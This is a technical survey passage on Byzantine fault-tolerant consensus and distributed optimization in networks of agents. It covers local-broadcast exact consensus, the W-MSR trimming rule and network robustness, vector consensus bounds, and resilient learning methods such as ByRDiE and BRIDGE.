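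Suppose the five-agent ring reaches the phase where agent 3 is the only suspect, and agent 3 really is the traitor. Agents 1, 2 and 5 hold 0, agent 4 holds 1, and agent 3 floods a 1. No suspect flooded 0, and two agents flooded 1, which is more than f, so agents 3 and 4 keep their value. Agent 1 receives a 1 from agent 3 through agent 2, and another from agent 4 through agent 5. It switches to 1, and agents 2 and 5 do the same. All the honest agents now hold 1, which is valid because agent 4 is honest and held 1 at the start of the phase.

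Over private links, agent 3 could send a 1 to agent 2 and a 0 to agent 4. If those two read its value directly, agent 2 would switch to 1 as before. But agent 4 would now count agent 3 among the agents with 0 and switch to 0, so the two would swap values instead of agreeing.

Even in a phase with the wrong suspects, an agent can only switch to a value that some honest agent held at the start of the phase, because among f + 1 separate paths with different starting points, at least one contains no traitor. Every value therefore stays valid, and once all honest agents agree, they stay in agreement through the remaining phases. F is guaranteed to include all the traitors in at least one phase, and in that phase the honest agents sort everyone identically and end up with the same value.

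The sorting rule also shows why the network conditions are sufficient. The number of suspects that flooded 0 determines which group keeps its value by default. If that group has more than f members, it keeps its value, and at most ⌊f/2⌋ suspects are in the other group. Removing those suspects leaves the network with connectivity of at least f + 1, which provides the necessary paths. If the default group has f or fewer members, its members may switch instead, and v is one of them. At most f − 1 of v's neighbours can then be in that group. Since v has at least 2f neighbours, at least f + 1 are in the other group and can reach v directly.

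The drawback is the running time. With 50 agents and f = 5, there are about 2.4 million suspect sets, and flooding takes 50 rounds for each. The algorithm is a proof that consensus is possible, but it is too slow to be practical on a large network.

A much faster algorithm works if the connectivity is at least 2f. *Exact Byzantine Consensus Under Local-Broadcast Model* (Naqvi, Khan and Vaidya, 2018) had already shown that connectivity 2f is sufficient and that ⌊3f/2⌋ + 1 is necessary. *Byzantine Consensus under Local Broadcast Model* (Khan and Vaidya, 2019) closed the gap between these two bounds with the slow algorithm. The bounds are equal for f = 1 and f = 2, so in those cases the fast algorithm works on every network where consensus is possible.

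The fast algorithm has three stages, each with at most n rounds. Agents flood their inputs, then flood reports of what they heard their neighbours transmit, and then decide. The algorithm works because a traitor's own transmissions are easier to verify than an honest agent's. If the sender is a traitor, only f − 1 other traitors can interfere with the 2f separate paths from it, so at least f + 1 paths deliver the same message. If the sender is honest, f traitors can spoil f of the paths and leave one too few to confirm the message. But to do that, each traitor must tamper with the message on a different path, and any agent that did receive the message reliably can then use the reports to identify all f traitors.

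Agents that have identified every traitor can ignore them. The other agents have all confirmed the same set of inputs, so they take the majority and pass on the result. Khan and colleagues left open whether a similarly fast algorithm exists for networks that only just meet the minimum conditions.

### When only some traitors can equivocate

In a real network, perhaps only one attacker has a directional antenna. For their hybrid model, in which at most t of the f Byzantine agents can equivocate, Khan and colleagues proved that consensus is possible if and only if

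- the connectivity is at least ⌊3(f − t)/2⌋ + 2t + 1, and
- every agent has at least 2f neighbours if t = 0, or every group of 1 to t agents has at least 2f + 1 neighbours outside the group if t > 0.

For f = 2, this gives the following minimums. The last column follows from the neighbour condition, and a fully connected network of that size meets all the requirements.

| Traitors that can equivocate (t) | Connectivity | Neighbours | Agents |
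|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 for each agent | 5 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 for each agent | 6 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 for each agent, and 5 outside each pair | 7 |

Five fully connected agents can tolerate two traitors that must send the same message to everyone, but the guarantee fails if even one of the two can equivocate by sending different messages to different agents. In general, the smallest network that can tolerate f traitors, t of which can equivocate, has 2f + 1 + t agents, so each potential equivocator adds one agent to the minimum. The required connectivity rises more slowly, by one for roughly every two equivocators.

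The agents need to know t, but not which traitors can equivocate. The modified algorithm tries every combination of two suspect sets, one of possible equivocators and one of traitors that can only broadcast. Agents ignore the values of suspected equivocators. They still count values from the other suspects, as they did with agent 3 in the ring, because everyone receives the same value from them.

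### One-way links

Radio links can be one-way, for example when a strong transmitter reaches agents whose signals are too weak to reach it. Tseng and Vaidya (2012) found in *Byzantine Consensus in Directed Graphs* that, for point-to-point communication, consensus still requires at least 3f + 1 agents and at least 2f + 1 incoming links per agent, but it does not require reliable communication between every pair of agents.

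In the simplest example, four fully connected agents reach consensus with f = 1 and each send the result to a fifth agent, which takes the majority and never sends anything. A less obvious example has two fully connected groups of seven agents and f = 2, with only four links from each group to the other. Consensus is still possible, even though guaranteeing that a message gets from one group to the other would require five links.

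The exact condition must hold for every way of setting aside up to f suspects and dividing the remaining agents into two non-empty groups. One group must be able to reach every member of the other by f + 1 separate paths that start from different agents and avoid the suspects. Khan, Tseng and Vaidya (2019), in *Exact Byzantine Consensus on Arbitrary Directed Graphs under Local Broadcast Model*, found that local broadcast relaxes this condition by allowing the paths to start from suspects, though suspects still can't relay messages along them.

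## Can agents converge by discarding their neighbours' extreme values?

Khan and colleagues' algorithms reach exact consensus, but every agent must know the network's layout and track messages relayed along many paths. If approximate consensus is enough, agents can use a much simpler method in which each agent, in each round, discards the most extreme values it receives and averages the rest.

Dolev and colleagues proposed discarding extreme values in fully connected networks when they introduced approximate consensus. In their method, as LeBlanc and colleagues describe it, each agent discards the f largest and f smallest values it receives and averages a carefully chosen subset of the rest. Later authors developed a family of such rules, known as mean-subsequence-reduced (MSR) algorithms. LeBlanc and colleagues generalized these to weighted MSR (W-MSR) and worked out which networks it succeeds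 on.

### The W-MSR rule

In each round, an honest agent takes three steps:

1. It collects its neighbours' values and sorts them.
2. It discards the f largest of the values above its own, or all of them if there are fewer than f. It then discards the f smallest of the values below its own, or all of them if there are fewer than f.
3. It moves to a weighted average of its own value and the values that remain.

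The weights can all be equal. If they aren't, each must stay above some fixed minimum α, because agents that gave each other less and less weight over time might never converge. An agent never discards its own value, which is the only one it knows came from an honest agent. Older MSR rules could discard an agent's own value if it was extreme.

An agent needs to know f and its neighbours' current values, and nothing about the rest of the network.

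The rule keeps honest values inside the honest starting range on any network, whether or not the adversaries equivocate. If an agent receives a value higher than every honest agent's current value, an adversary must have sent it. At most f of the agent's neighbours are adversaries, so the value must be one of the f largest, and the agent discards it. The same reasoning applies to values that are too low. A false value can therefore survive only if it lies between the lowest and highest honest values. Equivocation can still stop the honest agents from converging.

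### Three agents and one adversary

Suppose honest agents A and B and an adversary C are all linked, with f = 1 and equal weights. A starts at 0 and B at 1.

If C can equivocate, it can send 0 to A and 1 to B. A discards B's 1 because it is the only value above A's own, then averages its own 0 with C's 0 and stays at 0. B likewise discards A's 0, averages its own 1 with C's 1, and stays at 1. Each agent has discarded the only honest value it received and kept the false one. C can repeat this in every round, so A and B never agree.

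If C has to send both agents the same number c, the gap between them halves whatever c is:

| C's value | A moves to | B moves to | New gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| From 0 to 1 | c/2 | (1 + c)/2 | 1/2 |
| Above 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |

When c is between 0 and 1, A and B discard each other's values and move halfway towards c. When c is above 1, both discard it. A keeps B's value and moves halfway towards B, while B also discards A's value and stays where it is. The gap halves each round in both cases, so after ten rounds it is less than 0.001.

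C still has a lot of influence over the value A and B converge to. If it sends 0.9 in every round, they converge to 0.9. W-MSR keeps the final value within the range of the honest agents' starting values, but C can still bias it within that range.

Under plain averaging, the same conflicting messages would leave A and B closer together, at 1/3 and 2/3. But C could make the gap arbitrarily large by sending more extreme numbers, whereas under W-MSR it can't widen the gap at all.

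### Why a well-connected network can still fail

On sparser networks, W-MSR can fail even if every agent is honest. LeBlanc and colleagues give an example with eight agents in two groups of four. Each agent is linked to the other three in its group and to two agents in the other group. Let f = 2, and suppose one group starts at 0 and the other at 1. An agent at 0 receives three 0s and two 1s. It discards both 1s and stays at 0. The agents at 1 likewise discard both 0s they receive, so no agent ever changes its value.

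This network has eight agents and a connectivity of 5, which is enough for exact consensus over private links with two Byzantine agents. But W-MSR agents don't relay messages. Each agent receives values only from its neighbours, so it can't distinguish two honest neighbours with unusual values from two Byzantine ones.

Choosing a larger f as a precaution can therefore prevent convergence. With f = 1, the same eight agents would converge, even if one of them were a broadcast adversary.

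*Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (Zhang, Fata and Sundaram, 2012) describes a more extreme case, in which n agents are divided into two fully connected halves and each agent has a single link to the other half. With 100 agents the connectivity is 50, yet W-MSR with f = 1 can fail to reach consensus, again without any adversaries.

In both examples, the two groups have many links between them, but no individual agent has enough links to the other group. LeBlanc and colleagues call a group *r-reachable* if at least one member has r or more neighbours outside the group. A network is *r-robust* if, for every pair of non-empty groups with no members in common, at least one is r-reachable. The eight-agent network is 2-robust but not 3-robust.

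If an agent has f + 1 honest neighbours outside its group, and their values are all on the same side of its own, it can't discard all of those values. It has to move towards them, and other members of its group can then follow.

Robustness doesn't help if the agents with enough outside neighbours are adversaries. LeBlanc and colleagues show a 3-robust network with two groups in which only one agent per group has three outside neighbours. If those two agents are adversaries that never change their values, the groups' values stay apart when f = 2, even though neither adversary equivocates.

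They therefore define a stricter property. A network is *(r, s)-robust* if, for any two non-empty groups with no members in common, at least one of these statements is true:

- Every member of one group has at least r neighbours outside that group.
- Every member of the other group has at least r neighbours outside that group.
- The two groups together contain at least s agents that each have at least r neighbours outside their own group.

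With s = f + 1, there are too few adversaries to fill all of those positions. Setting s = 1 gives ordinary r-robustness.

### How robust does the network have to be?

LeBlanc and colleagues give conditions for both kinds of adversary. The "honest part" in the table is the network left after deleting the adversaries and their links.

| Adversaries | f-total: at most f in the network | f-local: at most f among each honest agent's neighbours |
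|---|---|---|
| Broadcast only | Whole network must be (f + 1, f + 1)-robust (necessary and sufficient) | Whole network must be at least (f + 1)-robust; (2f + 1)-robust is sufficient |
| Byzantine | Honest part must be (f + 1)-robust (necessary and sufficient) | Honest part must be (f + 1)-robust (necessary and sufficient) |

Nobody knows in advance which agents are adversaries, so the honest part of the network must pass the test for every placement of adversaries that the bound allows.

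The proof for f-total broadcast adversaries shows why their condition applies to the whole network. The highest honest value never rises and the lowest never falls, so each approaches a limit. If the two limits differed, all agents with values close to the upper limit could be put in one group and all those close to the lower limit in another. Robustness guarantees that one of the groups has an honest member with at least f + 1 neighbours outside its group. That agent must use at least one outside value with a weight of at least α, which pulls it away from its group's limit. The argument repeats until one group has no honest members left, which contradicts the assumption that the limits differ.

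A broadcast adversary sends all its neighbours the same value in each round, so the proof can place it in a group like any other agent. A Byzantine agent may appear to be in the upper group to some neighbours and in the lower group to others. The proof therefore can't count it as an outside neighbour of either group, so the honest agents need enough links among themselves.

Applying the Byzantine condition to the whole network would give the wrong answer for the three agents above. The triangle is 2-robust, so it would pass for f = 1. But after C is deleted, A and B have only one neighbour each, so the honest part is only 1-robust and fails.

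On fully connected networks, the f-total conditions give the same thresholds as exact consensus. A fully connected network of n agents is ⌈n/2⌉-robust (n/2 rounded up), which is the highest robustness any network of n agents can have. It is also (⌈n/2⌉, s)-robust for every s up to n.

- For broadcast adversaries, ⌈n/2⌉ must be at least f + 1, so n must be at least 2f + 1.
- For Byzantine agents, n − f honest agents remain, so ⌈(n − f)/2⌉ must be at least f + 1. This requires n to be at least 3f + 1.

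The minimum number of neighbours per agent is also the same as for exact consensus. However, W-MSR can fail even when there are enough agents and neighbours, as in the eight-agent network.

Requiring adversaries to broadcast restricts them less under the f-local bound, because different adversaries can lie to different neighbourhoods. LeBlanc and colleagues construct a 2f-robust network with two distant honest agents, one holding the lowest value and the other the highest. Each has 2f neighbours, half of them adversaries. The adversaries near the low agent always broadcast its value, and those near the high agent do the same with its value. Each of the two agents discards its f honest neighbours' values and never moves. Together the adversaries prevent the two agents from agreeing, as C did alone in the triangle, although none of them sends conflicting messages.

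A (2f + 1)-robust network is also safe against f-local Byzantine agents. Deleting the adversaries removes at most f neighbours from each honest agent, so the honest part is still (f + 1)-robust. Using this simple test therefore protects against equivocation without any extra links. However, the test is stricter than necessary, since a fully connected network needs 4f + 1 agents to pass it, while 3f + 1 would be enough for consensus.

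LeBlanc and colleagues also simulated 14 agents with f = 1. The adversary was the agent with the most neighbours, and it sent all of them the same value in each round. With plain averaging, it pushed the honest agents outside the range of their starting values and prevented consensus. With W-MSR, the honest agents converged, though more slowly when about half the links failed at random in nine out of every ten rounds. The simulations did not include an adversary that sent different values to different neighbours, so only the proof supports the Byzantine conditions.

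### Could a cleverer rule manage with fewer links?

The f-total condition for Byzantine agents originally came from Vaidya, Tseng and Liang (2012), in *Iterative Approximate Byzantine Consensus in Arbitrary Directed Graphs*. They expressed it in terms of partitions. Set aside any group of up to f suspects, and divide the other agents into a left group, a right group and, optionally, a middle group. The left and right groups can't be empty. At least one of the following must then be true:

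- Some agent on the left has at least f + 1 incoming links from the middle and right groups combined.
- Some agent on the right has at least f + 1 incoming links from the left and middle groups combined.

This is the same as requiring the honest part to be (f + 1)-robust wherever the adversaries are. Vaidya and colleagues proved that the condition is necessary even for rules that don't discard extremes, as long as each agent computes its next value from its current value and the values it has just received, and the new value stays within the current honest range.

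Suppose a network fails the condition. Start the left group at 0, the right group at 1, and the middle group anywhere in between. Let the suspects be Byzantine, and have them send −1 to the left group and 2 to the right group. An agent on the left now receives −1 from at most f agents and values above 0 from at most f others. There are two possibilities:

- The agents sending high values may be the liars. The honest values it knows of then run from −1 to 0, so it must not move above 0.
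- The agents sending −1 may be the liars. No honest value is then below 0, so it must not move below 0.

It can't tell which is true, so it has to stay at 0. By the same reasoning, agents on the right have to stay at 1. This requires the suspects to equivocate, because they have to send −1 to one side and 2 to the other.

Discarding extremes works on every network that meets the condition, so no other rule of this kind can succeed where it fails. To converge on other networks, agents would need to remember earlier rounds or relay messages.

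The condition implies that there are at least 3f + 1 agents, each with at least 2f + 1 incoming links, but these minimums aren't enough. Vaidya and colleagues give an example with f = 2 and seven agents in a circle, numbered 0 to 6. Each agent sends its value to the next five, so it reaches everyone except the agent just behind it. If agents 5 and 6 are the suspects, with agents 0 and 2 on the left and agents 1, 3 and 4 on the right, no agent has three incoming links from the other side. The network therefore fails the condition, even though each agent is missing only one incoming link.

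In a follow-up report, Vaidya and colleagues restate the condition in a way that may be easier to picture. They delete the suspects and then remove up to f incoming links from each remaining agent, as if it had discarded the values sent over them. The remaining network must have exactly one *source component*, a set of agents that can all reach one another and receive nothing from outside the set, no matter which links are removed. If there were two, the agents in each could keep their own value forever.

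The same report covers asynchronous networks, where an agent can't wait for every neighbour because a Byzantine one may never send anything. It therefore waits for all but f of them, and an adversary that controls the delays can ensure that the f missing values come from honest neighbours. The partition condition then requires 2f + 1 incoming links instead of f + 1. As a result, the network needs at least 5f + 1 agents, each with at least 3f + 1 incoming links.

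The proofs promise very little about speed. Vaidya and colleagues show that the gap between the highest and lowest honest values shrinks at least by a factor of

1 − αˡ/2

every l rounds, where l is the number of rounds it takes for one group's influence to spread to all the other honest agents. It can be as large as n − f − 1. With 13 agents, f = 2 and six neighbours each, α is 1/3 and l can be up to 10. In that case the bound only guarantees that the gap shrinks by about 0.0008% in ten rounds. This is a worst-case figure, and convergence may be far faster in practice, but a designer with a deadline can't rely on the proof alone.

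### Relaying messages to reduce the links needed

Agents can compensate for missing links by relaying one another's values. Take four agents in a ring, numbered in order, with f = 1. Agents 1 and 2 start at 0, and agents 3 and 4 start at 1. Under ordinary W-MSR, agent 1 receives 0 from agent 2 and 1 from agent 4. It discards the 1 and stays at 0. The other agents also keep their starting values, so the four never agree.

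Yuan and Ishii let messages travel up to l links, or hops. With two hops, agent 1 also receives agent 3's value twice, once through agent 2 and once through agent 4. It now has three messages with the value 1:

- agent 4's own value,
- agent 3's value, relayed by agent 4, and
- agent 3's value, relayed by agent 2.

No single agent sent or relayed all three values, so agent 1 can discard only two of them. It discards the first two, which an adversary at agent 4 could have made up, and keeps agent 3's value as relayed by agent 2. It averages this 1 with its own 0 and agent 2's 0, and moves to 1/3. By symmetry, agent 2 also moves to 1/3, and agents 3 and 4 move to 2/3.

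In Yuan and Ishii's general rule, an agent sorts the messages with values above its own and, starting from the highest, discards as many as f agents could account for. It does the same with the values below its own, starting from the lowest. To count the agents needed, it finds the smallest set that includes at least one agent from the path of every discarded message.

The definition of robustness can be extended by counting separate paths of up to l hops instead of direct neighbours. Agents then converge despite f broadcast adversaries if and only if the network is (f + 1, f + 1)-robust by this definition. In one example, every agent has four neighbours, and relaying values over two hops lets the network tolerate two broadcast adversaries instead of one.

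With no limit on the number of hops, Yuan and Ishii's condition is equivalent to the one Khan and colleagues found for exact consensus under local broadcast. Relaying can therefore replace all the extra links that W-MSR needs. However, agents then have to send many more messages, know the network's layout up to l hops away, and cope with longer delays. Yuan and Ishii's results are for broadcast adversaries, but they cite earlier work in which relaying also reduced the links needed against Byzantine agents.

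### Checking and building robust networks

Checking whether a large network is robust is hard because the definition covers every pair of non-overlapping groups. A network of 14 agents has about 2.4 million such pairs, and a network of 50 has about 4 × 10²³. The Byzantine condition is even harder to check directly, because the test has to be repeated for each possible placement of the adversaries.

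Zhang and colleagues proved that deciding whether a network is r-robust is coNP-complete for any r of 2 or more. If someone finds a pair of groups that fails the test, anyone can verify it quickly. But no known method can efficiently confirm, for every network, that no such pair exists, and most computer scientists believe there isn't one. Yuan and Ishii mention recent attempts to check particular networks with integer programming.

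Designers can avoid the problem by building a robust network from the start. Vaidya and colleagues suggest a "core network", in which 2f + 1 agents are all linked to one another and every other agent is linked to all of these core agents. It tolerates f Byzantine agents if there are at least 3f + 1 agents in total, even if some of the Byzantine agents are in the core. With 100 agents and f = 2, it has 485 links, compared with 4,950 in a fully connected network.

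LeBlanc and colleagues show that an (r, s)-robust network stays (r, s)-robust as agents are added one at a time, provided each newcomer receives values from at least r + s − 1 existing agents. To tolerate f broadcast adversaries, a designer can start with 2f + 1 fully connected agents and give each newcomer 2f + 1 links. Each newcomer can have the same number of links if the adversaries are Byzantine, but the starting network needs 4f + 1 fully connected agents to pass the simple (2f + 1)-robust test.

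Newcomers can link to any existing agents. If they favour those that already have many links, the network develops a few heavily connected hubs. Pirani, Mitra and Sundaram (2022) warn in *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* that removing the hubs can split such a network into several parts. LeBlanc and colleagues' guarantee still holds if the adversaries are hubs, provided there are no more than f adversaries.

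Networks whose links form at random are also likely to be robust. Zhang and colleagues studied networks in which each pair of agents has a link with probability p, independently of the other pairs. As the number of agents n grows, these networks become r-robust at the same threshold at which they become r-connected, namely

p = (ln n + (r − 1) ln ln n)/n.

With 1,000 agents and r = 3, this is about 11 neighbours per agent. The result describes what happens as n grows, so it doesn't guarantee anything about a particular network. It also assumes that links form independently. Robots or sensors in two tight clusters, where each agent has only a few links to the other cluster, would be more like the eight-agent example.

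## Does discarding extremes still work when agents learn a model?

In W-MSR, each agent holds a single number, and the honest agents only need to agree on some value within their starting range. Agents that train a model together hold a vector with one entry per parameter, and they need to find the vector that minimizes their average loss. Discarding extremes guarantees less here, and most of this weakening would occur even if adversaries had to send the same vector to every neighbor.

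### Trimming each coordinate separately

For single numbers, the honest range runs from the lowest honest value to the highest. For vectors, the equivalent is the *convex hull* of the honest vectors, which is the set of all their weighted averages with non-negative weights that sum to 1. For example, the hull of three points in a plane is the triangle with those points as corners.

Vaidya and Garg (2013), in *Byzantine Vector Consensus in Complete Graphs*, show that agents can leave the hull if they treat each coordinate as a separate problem. In their example, one of four agents is Byzantine, and the three honest agents hold these vectors:

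- (2/3, 1/6, 1/6)
- (1/6, 2/3, 1/6)
- (1/6, 1/6, 2/3)

Suppose the Byzantine agent sends everyone (0, 0, 0), and each agent drops the highest and lowest number in every coordinate and averages the other two. The four numbers in each coordinate are 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 0, so the result is (1/6, 1/6, 1/6). Each entry is within the honest range for its coordinate, but the entries add up to 1/2. The entries of every point in the honest hull add up to 1, so the result is outside the hull. If the entries are the probabilities of three outcomes, the result is not a valid probability distribution.

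### How many agents does it take to stay inside the hull?

Suppose three agents each announce a point in the plane, the points form a triangle, and one agent may be lying. If one corner is false, the convex hull of the honest points is the opposite edge. The agents don't know which corner is false, so a safe answer would have to lie on all three edges, and no point does.

When one of four agents is lying, a safe point always exists. If the four points are the corners of a quadrilateral whose diagonals cross, the agents can choose the crossing, because the liar's point is on only one diagonal and the other diagonal joins two points from honest agents. If instead one point is inside the triangle formed by the other three, the agents can choose that point, because either it is honest or the other three are.

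In d dimensions, a safe point is certain to exist only if there are at least (d + 1)f + 1 agents. Vaidya and Garg use Tverberg's theorem, by which any (d + 1)f + 1 points can be divided into f + 1 groups whose convex hulls share a point. The f liars can't be in all f + 1 groups, so at least one group is entirely honest, and its hull contains the shared point.

This argument assumes that every agent sees the same points, so it does not involve conflicting messages. Over private links, exact consensus also requires agents to agree on what those points are, which takes 3f + 1 agents. The requirement is then the larger of 3f + 1 and (d + 1)f + 1. Under local broadcast on a fully connected network, agents receive identical lists without a separate agreement step, so (d + 1)f + 1 is enough. In one dimension, the requirements are 3f + 1 over private links and 2f + 1 under local broadcast. In two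 or more dimensions they are equal, so equivocation no longer raises the number of agents needed for exact consensus.

Simpler methods, in which each agent repeatedly computes a new vector from its own and those it has just received, do need more agents as the dimension d grows. Vaidya (2013), in *Iterative Byzantine Vector Consensus in Incomplete Graphs*, proves that they need at least (d + 2)f + 1 agents. The argument uses d + 1 groups of f honest agents and another f agents that are Byzantine. One honest group starts at the origin, and each of the others starts one unit along a different axis. The Byzantine agents send each group that group's own starting point.

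An honest agent receives f vectors from each of the other groups, and any one of those groups could consist entirely of liars. Its own point is the only one that is safe whichever group is lying, so the agent never moves. C kept A and B apart in the same way in the triangle, where d = 1 and f = 1. A broadcast adversary couldn't do this on a fully connected network, because all honest agents would see the same vectors and could pick the same safe point.

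The following table gives the minimum number of agents for f = 1 on a fully connected network. The last column is for a model with 90,000 parameters, about the size of the digit-recognition model in Sinha and colleagues' experiments.

| Task | 1 number | 3 coordinates | 90,000 parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, synchronous, local broadcast | 3 | 5 | 90,002 |
| Exact, synchronous, private links | 4 | 5 | 90,002 |
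| Iterative, synchronous, private links | 4 | 6 | 90,003 |
| Approximate, asynchronous, private links | 4 | 6 | 90,003 |
| Iterative, asynchronous, private links | 6 | 8 | 90,005 |

These numbers are feasible for robots agreeing on a meeting point, but not for machine learning, where there would have to be more agents than model parameters. A model with a billion parameters would need over a billion agents to tolerate a single adversary.

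Vaidya's algorithm also requires a lot of computation. An agent finds a shared point for every set of (d + 1)f + 1 vectors it has received, then averages these points with its own vector. With 20 neighbours, three dimensions and f = 2, there are 167,960 such sets. Vaidya and Garg add that nobody knew a fast method for finding even one of these points when the dimension is large.

Vaidya proved a necessary condition and a sufficient condition for networks that aren't fully connected, but the sufficient one is stricter when d > 1. The sufficient condition requires each agent to have at least (d + 1)f + 1 incoming links. Vaidya also cites Mendes and Herlihy, who studied multidimensional approximate agreement in asynchronous systems in the same year.

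Methods for training models therefore usually don't guarantee a result inside the hull. They either trim each coordinate separately, which can produce a result outside it, or limit the effect of false vectors in another way, such as clipping.

### Why agents can't minimize the honest average

Staying within the honest range would not be enough for learning anyway, because the agents want the best point in that range. The ideal result minimizes the honest agents' average loss, which papers on optimization call *cost*. Su and Vaidya (2015), in *Byzantine Multi-Agent Optimization*, prove that no algorithm can guarantee this result if one agent may be Byzantine, even when the model is a single number x and the network is fully connected.

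Their proof uses costs like these, for four agents:

- Agent 1: (x + 1)², lowest at −1
- Agents 2 and 3: x², lowest at 0
- Agent 4: (x − 1)², lowest at 1

The average of the honest agents' costs is lowest at −1/3 if agent 4 is Byzantine and invented its cost, and at 1/3 if agent 1 is the Byzantine agent instead. In both cases, the Byzantine agent follows the protocol except that it starts with a false cost. Agents 2 and 3 receive the same messages either way, so they can't give the right answer in both cases.

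Checking for conflicting messages would not help here, because there are none. The adversary only has to lie about its own data, which no other agent can see.

Sundaram and Gharesifard (2016), in *Distributed Optimization Under Adversarial Nodes*, show how much damage an adversary can do by lying about its cost. Suppose three honest agents have costs (x − 1)², (x − 2)² and (x − 3)², and an adversary wants the answer to be 100. It claims a cost of (x − 394)². The average of the four costs is lowest at x = 100, so an algorithm that correctly minimizes the average will return 100. Nobody can detect the attack, because an honest agent could have had that cost.

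By their theorem, a single adversary can choose the output of any algorithm that always finds the exact minimum when all agents are honest and have convex cost functions with bounded slopes. Agents that want protection must therefore sometimes accept a worse answer even when nobody is attacking. Pirani and colleagues call this loss of optimality the "price of resilience".

### Minimizing a weighted average instead

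Su and Vaidya therefore set a weaker goal, in which the agents minimize a weighted average of the honest agents' costs. The weights are non-negative and add up to 1 but need not be equal. The most an algorithm can guarantee is that all but f of the honest agents have positive weight.

The four agents above show why. The answer must be between −1 and 0 if agent 4 is Byzantine, and between 0 and 1 if agent 1 is. Only 0 is acceptable in both cases, and it gives no weight to whichever of agents 1 and 4 is honest.

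Su and Vaidya reach this limit by discarding extreme slopes instead of extreme values. In one of their algorithms, all agents hold the same x and repeat three steps:

1. Each agent sends the slope of its cost at x to everyone, using a protocol that makes all honest agents record the same number.
2. The agents discard the f largest and f smallest slopes.
3. They take the midpoint between the largest and smallest slopes that remain, and move x a short distance in the opposite direction.

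In the example, the slopes at x are 2(x + 1), 2x, 2x and 2(x − 1). The agents discard the largest and smallest, so x moves to 0.

With ten agents, f = 3 and three actual adversaries, at least four of the seven honest agents have a weight of at least 1/8. If all ten agents are honest, at least seven have a weight of at least 1/14, but the other three may have none. Su and Vaidya also give a less demanding method, in which agents share only the minimums of their own cost functions and take a median before running exact consensus. With three actual adversaries, this method guarantees weight for only two of the seven honest agents.

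All these methods need 3f + 1 agents over private links, because they rely on exact agreement. Su and Vaidya state that 2f + 1 would be enough on a broadcast channel, but they give no proof.

### Adding a gradient step to W-MSR

Sundaram and Gharesifard's method avoids the extra work of reaching exact agreement in every round. Each agent applies W-MSR and then takes a gradient step on its own objective function. The step sizes shrink towards zero so that the gradient steps eventually become too small to pull the agents apart, but they must sum to infinity so that agents can move as far as they need to.

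The honest agents agree in the limit, and end up between the lowest and the highest of their individual minimums, if either of these conditions holds:

- There are at most f broadcast adversaries in total, and the network is (f + 1, f + 1)-robust.
- There are at most f Byzantine agents among each honest agent's neighbours, and the network is (2f + 1)-robust.

Equivocation works in the triangle as it did against plain W-MSR. If A minimizes x² and B minimizes (x − 1)², C can keep A at 0 and B at 1. These are the answers they would have found alone, so they gain nothing from working together. If C could only broadcast, the triangle would meet the first condition, and A and B would have to agree.

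The agents can agree without settling on an answer, though. Sundaram and Gharesifard describe five fully connected agents with f = 1. Three honest agents have the cost x², a fourth honest agent has (x − 9)², and the fifth agent is a broadcast adversary. The adversary starts by copying the first three. Those three discard the fourth agent's value as too high, and all the honest agents drift towards 0.

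The adversary then jumps to a value above the fourth agent's. The three discard the adversary's value instead, and the fourth agent pulls everyone towards a compromise between 0 and 9. When they get close, the adversary goes back to copying the three. It can repeat this forever, so the honest agents swing back and forth together without settling.

The answer can also be far from the best one. In another of their examples, three quarters of the agents form a fully connected core. Each core agent has a link to exactly one outer agent, and each outer agent has links to three core agents. All agents are honest, the core agents' costs are lowest at 0, and the outer agents' costs are lowest at b. The average cost is lowest at b/4.

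But if f = 1 bounds the number of adversaries among each agent's neighbours, the outer agents could all be adversaries that only pretend to prefer b. Any algorithm that guarantees a result within the honest range must allow for this and return 0. In a network of 100 agents, 25 honest ones would have no influence on the result. The size of this error depends on the largest set of agents that could all be adversaries under the f-local bound, and finding that set is NP-hard.

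### When redundancy restores the exact answer

These limits apply when an agent's cost can be any function. They disappear if the honest costs overlap enough that the agents can find the same minimum without any few of them. Suppose four sensors in two dimensions are trying to locate a target, and each measures the direction to it. Each measurement gives a line through the target, and the sensor's cost is the squared distance from that line. Any two of the true lines cross only at the target.

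If one sensor lies, the others can look for a point where at least three lines meet. Any three lines include at least two honest ones, so the only such point is the target. The others would all find the target even if the liar sent each of them a different false line, because each has all three honest lines.

The general condition is *2f-redundancy*, which means that the combined cost of any n − f agents is minimized at the same points as the combined cost of any n − 2f agents from among them. In the example, n − 2f is 2, and any two honest lines are enough to locate the target. *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* (2021) reports that agents can find the exact minimum of the honest costs if and only if this condition holds. *A Survey on Fault-tolerance in Distributed Optimization and Machine Learning* (2021) attributes the condition to Gupta and Vaidya, who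 argued that it arises naturally in distributed sensing and learning.

Real measurements contain noise, so the lines would only nearly meet. A relaxed version of the condition allows the minimums to differ by up to some distance ε, but the agents' answer is then only close to the true minimum.

The condition guarantees only that a solution exists, and a particular algorithm may need further assumptions. *Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Decentralized Optimization under Minimal Redundancy* (2020) presents a decentralized method that finds the exact minimum under 2f-redundancy if the average honest cost is also strongly convex (it curves upwards at or above some minimum rate) and the share of Byzantine agents is small enough. *Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Peer-to-Peer Distributed Gradient-Descent* (2021) combines trimming each coordinate with a rule that eliminates suspicious gradients.

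### ByRDiE and BRIDGE

ByRDiE (Yang and Bajwa, 2019) and its successor BRIDGE (Fang, Yang and Bajwa, 2022) are two well-known methods for training models by trimming, and both rely on a statistical form of redundancy. They assume that each agent's data are independent samples from the same distribution. With enough data, all honest agents then have nearly the same cost function, and any weighted average of these functions has nearly the same minimum. It therefore matters little that trimming gives honest agents unequal and unpredictable weights.

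ByRDiE trains one parameter at a time. Agents exchange their current values for that parameter, discard the f largest and f smallest values they receive, average the rest with their own, and take a gradient step for that parameter. This turns a problem with many dimensions into a series of one-dimensional ones. But the agents need at least one round of messages for each parameter, so a single pass through a model with 90,000 parameters takes at least 90,000 rounds.

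BRIDGE is faster than ByRDiE because agents exchange whole vectors. In its trimmed-mean version, they trim every coordinate in the same round and then take an ordinary gradient step. Other versions replace the trimmed mean with a median or another robust rule. ByRDiE's guarantee is for convex losses, whereas BRIDGE's also covers some non-convex ones.

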